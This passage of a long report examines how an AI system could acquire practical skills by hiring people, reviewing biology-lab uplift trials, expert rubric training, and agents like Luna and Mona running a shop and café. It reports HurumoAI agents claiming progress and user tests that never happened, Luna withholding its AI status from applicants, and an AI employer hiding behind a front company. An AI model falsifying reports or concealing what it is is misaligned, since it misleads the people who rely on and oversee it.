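Participants also had to know when to ask for help and what to ask. Two in five of those with AI never showed it a photograph of their work, and those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than text. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

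Unlike these chatbots, an AI employer could watch through a camera, as in Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, and point out mistakes the novice hadn't noticed. It could also choose the materials itself and find a video of the right technique. The trial tested AI as a reference tool under the novice's control, so its results probably understate what the same models could have done as supervisors.

### Smaller trials and tests on a computer

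A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a more encouraging result, but only ten people took part. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common three-day exercise. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

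Chance could easily explain that gap. If four of the ten would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people had succeeded with AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues put the total without AI at three, but their counts for the two attempts add up to two.

Staff offered help to anyone who got stuck, which makes the trial a poor test of AI alone. But it resembles an arrangement an AI employer might choose, in which one experienced technician looks after several novices. The AI would answer routine questions, and the technician would step in when someone couldn't continue.

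In the Los Alamos team's early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech lacked information about the volunteers' equipment and often told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. An AI that ran its own laboratory could avoid both problems by learning exactly which machines it had and giving one instruction at a time.

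In 2025, Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial with eight people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, lists the trial's result as no evidence of uplift. A trial this small could have missed anything except a very large effect.

AI made a much bigger difference when novices did all their work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it.

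Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On one set of virology questions, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts did better only on a set of molecular biology questions, where they scored 33% and the novices 25%.

The best models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one laboratory knowledge test, the best model scored 61% by itself, but novices with AI scored 42%. An AI employer wouldn't have to rely on novices for planning, because it could make the decisions itself and leave its staff only the physical work.

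Zhang's and Hong's teams tested models from about the same period, so their results can be roughly compared, although the participants and tasks differed. The gain was threefold on a computer and perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory, and the difference suggests how much of the models' help is lost in physical work. The DNA task showed that some of this loss also came from people using the models poorly and from the models' mistakes.

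### Dividing tacit knowledge into parts

People who study AI and biology disagree about what this loss means. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes a memory for movements and sensations that reading can't supply. Others think the term "tacit knowledge" makes a collection of mostly learnable skills sound like a single barrier. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a 2025 paper for RAND that AI models can put into words many elements of technical work that people assume only experience can teach.

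*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, sorts skills by how long they take to learn, drawing on the group's combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. Collins's categories explain why a skill is hard to pass on, but Jia and colleagues point out that a bodily skill can be quick to learn, while a judgment that someone could in principle explain may take years. The table compares their estimates with the trial results.

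| Skill | Time to learn | Evidence from the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | About four in five novices learned to measure liquids accurately, with or without AI |
| Carrying out a whole procedure | Weeks to months | Most novices managed to grow cells, but few completed the harder tasks |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Novices with AI needed fewer attempts to grow cells, which may partly reflect this skill |
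| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Little, because the laboratory was already set up |
| Diagnosing new kinds of failure | Years | Little, because the tasks were all well established |

The trials support the estimates at the quicker end of this scale fairly well. They can't confirm those at the slower end, which are based on the scientists' own experience. They also don't show that a model that can explain a skill can teach it.

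The scale also shouldn't be applied to other trades unchanged. Manual technique is what people learn fastest in a biology laboratory, but it may be what they learn slowest in scraping slideways, which takes years to master. An AI could probably turn a careful novice into a useful laboratory assistant within weeks, but not into a good fitter in that time. But blue dye shows a fitter the result of each pass at once, while a cell biologist's mistake may take days to appear.

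Dividing skills in this way would still help an AI decide whom to hire. It could give routine jobs to novices and save its scarce experts for adapting procedures and working out why something failed. It would then need far fewer experienced people than if it staffed the whole laboratory with experts.

### Skilled staff and experiments proposed by AI

Experienced staff can also catch bad advice before it wastes a week of their work. Several projects have paired AI with laboratories that already had such staff. In December 2025 OpenAI reported on a project in which its GPT-5 model proposed changes to a routine laboratory procedure and scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio tested them. The model then used the results to propose further changes. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the original. OpenAI didn't show how much human experts would have improved the procedure in the same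 number of attempts.

A second project used even less human labour. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of a method for making proteins by 40%. Ginkgo's robots ran the experiments, while people prepared materials and supervised. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty remembered how strange it was to see the first laboratory notebook entry that a model had written (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*).

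In both projects, the AI relied on humans or robots for manual skills it lacked. The staff and equipment were already in place, and the AI was improving established methods that quickly produced numerical results. An AI that hired or bought a working laboratory could expect similar conditions.

Choosing the next experiment is harder when the evidence is messy. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and compared their choices with what the laboratories had decided. The two best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one.

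One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it. An experienced scientist might therefore help an AI a lot just by pointing out what deserves attention, which takes much less time than teaching a skill. But a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only good one, so the 41% figure may understate how sensible the agents' choices were.

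Everyday laboratory work is also messier than the published research that models are trained on. Scientists regularly deal with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, whereas older tests of AI mostly used charts and images chosen for papers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) therefore introduced a test based on 100 routine tasks. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

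Interviews with scientists suggest some reasons. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do physical research, on subjects from nuclear fusion to wild chimpanzees. Most used AI for programming or planning but seldom during hands-on work. One neuroscientist's experiments required six months of training rats, three months of building implants and surgery that could last 16 hours. He was reluctant to follow an AI's advice when one mistake could waste all of that.

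Others couldn't easily consult an AI. A fusion laboratory banned phones, laptops and even paper notebooks from its clean rooms, and a biochemist's gloves were often covered in chemicals. An AI could solve some of these problems by installing its own screens or microphones. But a field robotics researcher couldn't find the words to tell ChatGPT how her robot was moving. Like the experts Polanyi described, the person at the bench may be unable to describe what the AI needs to know.

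The same interviews show skilled people using AI to work outside their speciality. A primate researcher building equipment in the field asked ChatGPT which tool and blade would cut acrylic. A psychologist used it to find a fault in a computer's graphics card when she was about to cancel a day of experiments. An AI that hires people might therefore need fewer specialists than there are trades involved, because a capable technician with good advice could cover several trades at a basic level.

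Close supervision might be less welcome. Eight of the 12 scientists preferred an assistant that mostly waited for a question, and one said that constant reminders would drive her nuts, though some wanted a warning before a costly mistake. An AI that directed every movement might suit novices but annoy the experienced people it most needed to keep. These are the opinions of a small group, many early in their careers, and Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether AI improved anyone's work.

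It is hard to tell whether experts gain more from AI than novices do, because the hands-on trials by Hong's and Romero-Severson's teams tested only novices. OpenAI compared the two groups in a written planning exercise with GPT-4, published in 2024. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten among 50 biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 points among 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a similar exercise that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 64% with AI and 37% with the internet only. Experts can benefit from AI, at least in written exercises, and they are better placed than novices to notice wrong answers.

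### What newer models change

The novice trials at Cambridge and Los Alamos no longer show how much a current AI would help a beginner. Their participants used models from 2025 or earlier, and AI had advanced a long way by late 2026. This is clearest in the DNA task, where Rodriguez and colleagues traced many failures to errors that newer models don't make. The 5.2% completion rate is therefore not good evidence of a limit on what AI guidance can achieve.

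Some findings from these trials will still hold as models improve. The group with only the internet shows what novices can do without AI. The trials also show that a person can have a workable plan and still fail at the bench. A newer model might reduce those failures by spotting mistakes earlier, but nobody can tell from the old results by how much.

Hands-on trials go out of date quickly because they are slow to organise. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to one of its organisers, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four new leading models came out while the participants were still at work. Medical trials also lag behind new models. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the typical randomised trial of a medical language model tested one released 21 months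 before the results appeared.

Some later tests avoid the delay by leaving out the physical work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices using different models wrote plans but never entered a laboratory. The company says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI's newest model had to carry out simulated laboratory work by itself. Such tests can show that the advice has improved, but not how often a novice will carry it out correctly.

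Active Site plans to repeat its trial and would like to include more experienced people, such as doctoral students. According to the METR article, trials with experts will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. Developers are also trying to reduce the need for people to do the physical work. The laboratory agent in *BioAgent* (2026) learned 20 skills from six hours of human teaching, so an AI might hire some experts mainly to train its machines.

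## What paid experts can teach an AI system directly

AI developers already pay doctors, lawyers, engineers and many other professionals to train their models. When this works, the model keeps the expert's skill after the expert has left, and every copy of the model has it too. An AI that lacked practical know-how could hire experts to train it in the same way.

### From an expert's judgment to a trained model

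Experts do much of this work by writing tasks and detailed scoring guides called rubrics. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing a rubric to designing the bar exam. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Surge AI, which sells such material.

An expert invents a realistic task, such as drawing up a schedule under many constraints, and writes a reference answer. The expert then lists 10 to 40 criteria for a good answer, each of which a grader can mark as met or not met. A second expert reviews the result, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement.

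The criteria have to reflect what the user wants, which may differ from the literal request. Suppose a user summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Surge's experts therefore restate the user's purpose in their own words before writing any criteria, and this records some of their unspoken judgment.

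Another language model grades the answers, so the expert has to check that it applies each criterion correctly. The expert marks an answer by hand and compares that mark with the grader's. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct mark changes, and checks whether the grader's mark changes too. One criterion was that a poem should avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged the words "his heart". The expert had to explain that only repeated stressed consonants counted.

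During training, the model attempts each task and receives a reward. Leaving aside some bonuses and penalties, the reward is

*r* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of criteria and each *s* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria earns more than one that meets 15, so the model can improve even if it never produces a perfect answer.

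### The market for experts

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, is one of the largest recruiters. According to Advisor Perspectives, it was paying about 30,000 people by the hour in early 2026, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, often on behalf of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In November its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that a new investment valued Mercor at $20 billion and that its network had more than five million experts.

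That number is a poor measure of how much work experts do. 茄子 (2026), citing a financial document in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from model developers, and paid about two-thirds of its revenue, roughly $410 million, to contractors. Fortune (2026) gives an average rate of $86 an hour, from Mercor's website. At that rate, the money would buy about 4.8 million hours, equal to six months of full-time work by fewer than 5,000 people. Many contractors work part-time, so the number of people is higher, but most of the five million can't have done much paid work.

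Pay for experts who train AI models varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared advertised rates for roles open to Americans in early December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance, Surge offered $300 an hour, while the lowest-paying platform offered $24.

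Experts' tests also cover some fields much better than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 208 of 923 American occupations have at least one task that public AI tests cover with five or more questions. Twelve groups of mostly office, professional and sales jobs account for 193 of these. The other ten groups, which include factory production, construction and repair, and with them a fitter's trade, have only 15 covered occupations out of 382. Developers' private training data may reach further, and Mercor has a commercial reason to point out gaps.

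Buyers have trouble judging what they get, as Cohen and Levinthal would have predicted. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes model developers who began testing whether purchased data improved their models, then blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor. It also relays reports that some suppliers sold AI-generated material with an expert's endorsement.

### How far the training carries over

Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 expert-written tasks, mostly business writing, scheduling and similar office work. On new tasks of the same kind, the share of criteria it met rose by 15.5 percentage points, almost matching a model about 60 times its size that had not had this training. Its scores also rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests that were not used in training.

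These are large gains from a modest amount of data. But the outside tests also measured how well a model follows complicated instructions, so they don't show that training in one profession helps with another. Surge has an interest in good results, and a small model has more room to improve than a leading one.

*Autorubric* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with 402 tasks and about seven expert-chosen criteria for each. The model improved most in style, phrasing and format, but it still failed some criteria about facts and content. Its gains on an outside test were small enough to be due to chance. The two experiments suggest that models improve mainly on the kinds of task the experts wrote down, and somewhat on closely related ones.

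An advanced AI might be able to write most of its rubrics and pay experts only to correct them. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small model trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples with AI-written rubrics beat competing systems that had used about ten times as much data. The AI would need experts' corrections most in trades like scraping, where the books it learned from leave out much of what distinguishes good work.

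### Judgments that experts can't put into words

A rubric can contain only what someone has put into words. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* argues that this limit applies to AI in general, because people have to articulate tacit knowledge before an AI can learn it. In October 2026, Spangher, Huang and colleagues, a mostly Stanford team, published evidence against so strict a limit. Their paper, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measures how much of people's judgment written criteria can capture and whether a model can learn the rest from examples.

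Researchers collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They took the judgments from decisions people had already made, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many votes a joke received, rather than asking anyone for ratings.

For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared three models:

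- The verifiable model used only checks that a computer program can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass.
- The articulable model added criteria in plain language, such as whether a proof skips steps, and a language model judged whether each text met them.
- The full model also learned directly from the texts and people's choices, so it could pick up patterns that nobody had described.

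They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that written criteria recover is then

(AUC of the articulable model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

For readers' votes on short stories, the articulable model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulable model's margin above 0.5 was therefore 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%, of the full model's.

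| What the models predicted | Share recovered by written criteria |
|---|---|
| Coding decisions, depending on the task | 72–92% |
| Mathematics decisions, depending on the task | 74–92% |
| Readers' votes on jokes | About 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Readers' votes on short stories | 57% |
| Editors' best-of lists of stories | All of it |

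To test whether the missing share came from incomplete or badly worded criteria, Spangher and colleagues kept searching until new criteria added almost nothing, and estimated the value of any they had missed. They also improved the wording, tried stronger judges and corrected for accidental clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a text, but the gap remained. When the articulable and full models disagreed about which paper would be cited more, the full model was right about four times as often.

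The gap also tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgment. This fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge, which a group holds through its shared life. But Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge. No expert wrote criteria for the study, and a good expert might have put more into words than the automatic search found. Some of the outcomes are also poor measures of quality, since papers are cited for being fashionable as well as for being good.

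Even so, the full model learned something from people's choices that the written criteria didn't contain, which Brookings's argument would rule out. But this study drew on millions of texts, whereas an expert who judged one item a minute would give only 2,400 verdicts in a 40-hour week. An AI might learn more about the machine-tool trade's standards from a company's old inspection records, with measurements of the surfaces that inspectors passed and rejected, than from a week with the company's best inspector.

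Such records would be inconsistent, though. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. More rules didn't fix this, but having inspectors review each other's work helped. An AI trained on one inspector's verdicts might learn that person's habits along with the trade's standard.

### Recording people at work

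Recordings capture what experts do without requiring them to explain it. According to 硅星人Pro, Chinese model developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of how someone used an application, and about 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500, for a record of a complete piece of work. At that price, a thousand would cost about $1.5 million. These prices show how much developers want the data, but not how much their models learn from it.

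Office work suits this method because the screen shows nearly everything the worker sees and does. The model can then practise in copies of business software, where it can attempt a task thousands of times without doing real damage. Foody writes that Deeptune, a company Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications so that AI agents can rehearse professional tasks.

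A camera worn by a fitter would record much less of the skill. It would show where the scraper went and what the dye looked like before each stroke, which is good evidence of how the fitter decides where to cut. An AI could also capture the pressure by adding a force sensor to the tool, and could measure the surface after each pass, as Nikon measured its artisan's finished work. The cameras above the desks in Shenzhen may be producing similar records of how engineers take lithography components apart, but nobody has published what a machine learned from them.

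Developers can also teach a robot by demonstration. A person guides the robot's arm through a task while a computer records the arm's movements and the images from the robot's cameras. A model then learns which movement to make in each situation. This avoids a problem with videos of human workers, whose hands are built differently from the robot's.

The laboratory agent in *BioAgent* needed an average of 18 minutes of human teaching per skill. At that rate, an expert could teach a robot well over a hundred simple operations in a working week. Scraping would probably take far longer, because every casting is slightly different and the right stroke depends on the result of the last one.

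### What a model keeps after a week with an expert

A language model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can follow an expert's explanation during a conversation, but it starts the next conversation without that explanation. To keep the lesson, the system must save notes and reread them later, or its developer must retrain the model. Current models mostly lack what researchers call "continual learning", the ability to improve through experience on the job.

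Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* describes a journalist's attempt to use the note-taking approach to teach an AI her editor's job. She gave an agent running Claude Fable 5 nearly six years of the newsletter's posts, every edit he had made to her articles and almost a year of the team's chat messages. The agent wrote itself a style guide, compared its columns with his and revised its instructions. Its arguments became more concrete, and he accepted its first pitch for a column.

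The agent did less well as an editor. The journalist found about 30% of its comments useful, compared with about 95% of the newsletter editor's. It once objected to her calling an angry social media post a "dunk", a word the newsletter's writers would have considered normal. This is one person's impression of one agent, but the agent had far more of the editor's work to study than an expert could produce in a week. Notes evidently captured much of the newsletter's style but less of its editor's judgment.

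Retraining can teach a model more than notes can, but it needs more examples than one expert can write in a week. Suppose each task takes four hours to write, grade and check. One expert would finish ten in a 40-hour week, so a set of 1,000, like the one Mehta and colleagues used, would take 100 experts a week. At Mercor's average rate, their pay would be about $344,000. Training can be cheap for a small model; the AI grader in the *Autorubric* experiment cost about $12. A well-funded AI could therefore collect a profession's written judgments in weeks if it hired many people at once.

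An AI system can learn a single fact from an expert just by saving a note. If a fitter mentions that one foundry's castings warp, the system can save that sentence in a file, and every copy of the AI can use it the same day.

### Which of Collins's kinds this reaches

Paying experts works best for relational knowledge, which people could state but haven't. Foody distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it, and paid experts can explain a good deal of both. According to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, some contractors keep their regular jobs while they train models, and Foody has acknowledged that their work could expose trade secrets.

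An AI can learn part of a group's collective knowledge if the group has left a large record of its decisions. The full model in Spangher and colleagues' study learned some of a community's taste this way. But a community's standards change, so the AI would need new records or current members to keep up.

Written tasks and rubrics convey almost none of the somatic knowledge, or bodily skill, that people gain through practice. Recordings with force sensors could capture some of it, and robots can already learn simple manual skills from demonstrations. A fitter paid to explain the trade for a week would teach an AI which foundries to avoid and roughly what fitters consider a good surface, but the AI still couldn't scrape a surface to that standard.

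## AI agents that hire and manage people

An AI that hires experts to build something must find candidates, agree on their pay, order materials, schedule their work and notice if it is going badly. In 2026 a few AI agents began hiring and managing real employees, though in a shop and a café, where the work is much easier than building machine tools.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the company gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles,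 prints and games. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone.

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. By August it had hired three people, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

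Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse people and put off good candidates. That is an ordinary concern for a recruiter, whereas an AI behind a front company would hide the same fact to avoid discovery.

Luna's employees legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and reviews important decisions. At the launch, the company said that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (Fortune, 2026). *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. In one week, Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell artists' work, and changes to the staff schedule. When a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy, it asks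 the people at Andon Labs, whom it calls the Board.

The shop has not made a profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected one. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a post written from an AI agent's point of view, puts the remaining balance at $61,186 in mid-August. A reporter SFGate sent in September found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In December, KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* included a photograph of the shop's tablet displaying an unexplained figure of $26,247.21. If that was the balance, the shop had used up nearly three-quarters of its money in about eight months.

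These losses are weak evidence about Luna's ability as a manager, because many new shops lose money at first and nobody gave a human manager the same lease and budget for comparison. The way Luna handled one employee is better evidence.

### The employee who was late

Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before it hired this employee. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 and let the other 11 pass. The employee had also bought snacks with the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

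Someone who is late that often reaches a third late arrival after about four shifts on average (3 × 23 / 17 ≈ 4.1), so a manager who remembered the handbook would by then have had grounds for a formal warning. But Luna had lost track of the handbook and took weeks to do anything about the contract. Accounts differ on how much it did in the meantime. The Next Web describes warnings and extra training, while LobsterBlog claims that Luna and its counterpart at a café in Stockholm forgave all 27 late arrivals at the two businesses without any warnings. Both could be partly right if Luna sent friendly reminders that didn't count as formal warnings.

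Andon Labs staff eventually stepped in and told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna first recommended a formal warning. It changed this to dismissal only after a staff member told it about earlier warnings and prompted it further, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and told the employee themselves, because Luna thought a conversation would be best.

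Andon Labs announced the dismissal in August 2026 as the first by an AI boss that it knew of. It called the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". That description may still give Luna too much credit for the decision. Luna's first recommendation followed the handbook, which required a formal warning before dismissal. A human employee asked twice to reconsider whether a colleague was the right fit would also have guessed what answer the boss wanted. The case shows that Luna could apply a rule once someone had pointed it out, but it is weak evidence that Luna could decide for itself when to dismiss an employee.

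### Which model was in charge

News reports differ on which model Luna was running. SFist (2026) named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, as did The Next Web in August. But The Star and TechFeed report that Luna was using the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. Andon Labs probably changed the model after the shop opened, and The Next Web probably repeated the launch details. The tablet in KQED's December photograph showed the name Claude Fable 5.2, so Andon Labs had upgraded Luna again by then.

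Andon Labs also replayed the case of the employee who was late with other leading models. The Star reports that the most advanced ones reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. When an employee's interests conflicted with those of the business, GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, sided with the employee 63% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time, according to LobsterBlog.

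An AI employer's strictness therefore depends a good deal on its training, and a developer could change it. Forgetting is a different problem, and replaying a case doesn't test for it, because the person replaying the case has already noticed that it needs considering. Luna had failed to notice it in the preceding weeks.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put another agent, Mona, in charge. Mona ran on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes a competent start in which Mona, with a budget of $21,000, arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the agent posted the job, read the applications, held phone interviews and made offers by itself.

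Running the café from day to day went worse. By about 10 May the café had taken in $5,700, a little over $200 a day, and had spent more than $16,000 of its budget, partly on setting up. Mona sometimes ordered too much bread, and sometimes ordered it so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can consider at one time. Once an old order dropped out of that window, Mona could no longer take it into account.

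In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the model's fees equalled or exceeded its sales. That is a serious problem for a café, but the fees would matter far less in a machine-tool workshop, where one sale could pay for months of computing. An AI that wanted machines for its own use also wouldn't have to attract passers-by, as a café does.

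### A company of agents and a market for errands

The journalist Evan Ratliff had tried a more extreme arrangement in 2025, when he founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which AI agents held nearly all the jobs, including chief executive. The company later took on a human intern. Ratliff wrote in Wired that his agents often reported progress they hadn't made, including user tests that never took place. They tended to do nothing until instructed, and then to keep going for too long. After he joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the computing he had paid for.

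False reports of this kind would do more damage in a workshop than in a software company. If an AI manager recorded an inspection that never happened, staff might build a faulty casting into a machine and discover the fault only months later. Ratliff's agents were older than Luna and Mona, though, and he built them from commercial tools with simple forms of memory.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single tasks in the physical world, such as collecting a parcel. More than 500,000 people signed up, but agents and their owners posted far fewer tasks, and people completed fewer still. This suggests that an AI wouldn't have much trouble finding people willing to do simple errands. The number of sign-ups is weak evidence about skilled work, because signing up takes a few minutes and carries no commitment. If one person in 10,000 on the site were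 a fitter who could scrape slideways (the sliding surfaces of machine tools), there would be about 50 such fitters. An agent would still have to work out who they were, how good they were, and whether they would leave a steady job for the work it offered.

### How well the agents managed

The agents planned best when a job had a clear end, such as getting a permit or opening a shop. They did worse when a plan had to stay consistent over weeks or fit local conditions. According to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on sale. In a workshop, a similar mistake might mean ordering castings too large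 for the crane, and a replacement could take months to arrive.

Paying people was easier. According to LobsterBlog, Luna and Mona offered more than the market rate and raised their offers when applicants negotiated. One of them offered to send an employee its own money through the payment app Venmo, though it had no account there. An AI with a large budget could afford generous wages. If five fitters each expected $80,000 a year, paying them 50% more would add $200,000, which is not much for a company that has to buy heavy machinery.

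The agents were also lenient about working hours, which sometimes harmed the business or the employee. They approved every request for time off, including seven that came with less than two days' notice and left the shop closed. Luna also let an employee who was saving for a car work every day in May, which violated California labour law. It later said it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one". An AI manager this eager to please might also accept unfinished work from an expert, such as a slideway that needed another day of scraping.

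Coordination failed in more basic ways. The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and had to email all its employees to ask whether anyone could come in. In June two visitors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. Customers normally order from Luna by telephone, and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take payment. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent them payment links that didn't work and instructions that contradicted each other, and the mugs arrived broken.

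An AI manager could have avoided much of this by letting employees act without it. But it would then have to know whom to trust, and the agents were poor judges of people and their work. Luna once chose a painter in Afghanistan for a shop front in San Francisco, apparently because of a website's alphabetical menu of locations. Its short interviews were less unusual, since human shop managers often hire after a brief talk and learn later who is unreliable. Luna's larger failing was making so little use of what it learned later. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, it would probably have even more difficulty judging fitters, because a late arrival is far easier to recognise than a badly scraped surface.

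The agents were worst at noticing problems, and their employees partly made up for this. Luna's logo, a moon with a face, came out slightly different on the mural and on each kind of merchandise. In Stockholm, the baristas pointed out that the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking eggs in a high-speed oven, and the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. They later set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf displaying Mona's strangest purchases to customers.

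The egg incident shows one way hired experts could help an AI that lacks practical knowledge. The baristas knew more about the kitchen than their AI manager and felt free to contradict it. If the AI listened, an experienced fitter could likewise refuse a bad instruction that a novice might carry out. An AI that hired mostly beginners to save time would lose some of this protection.

Employees may also take advantage of an inattentive manager. One of Luna's employees told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, because his boss was "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about the shop's failure to make money than about the dismissal. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes a much harsher description of working under an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting".

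### What better models can fix

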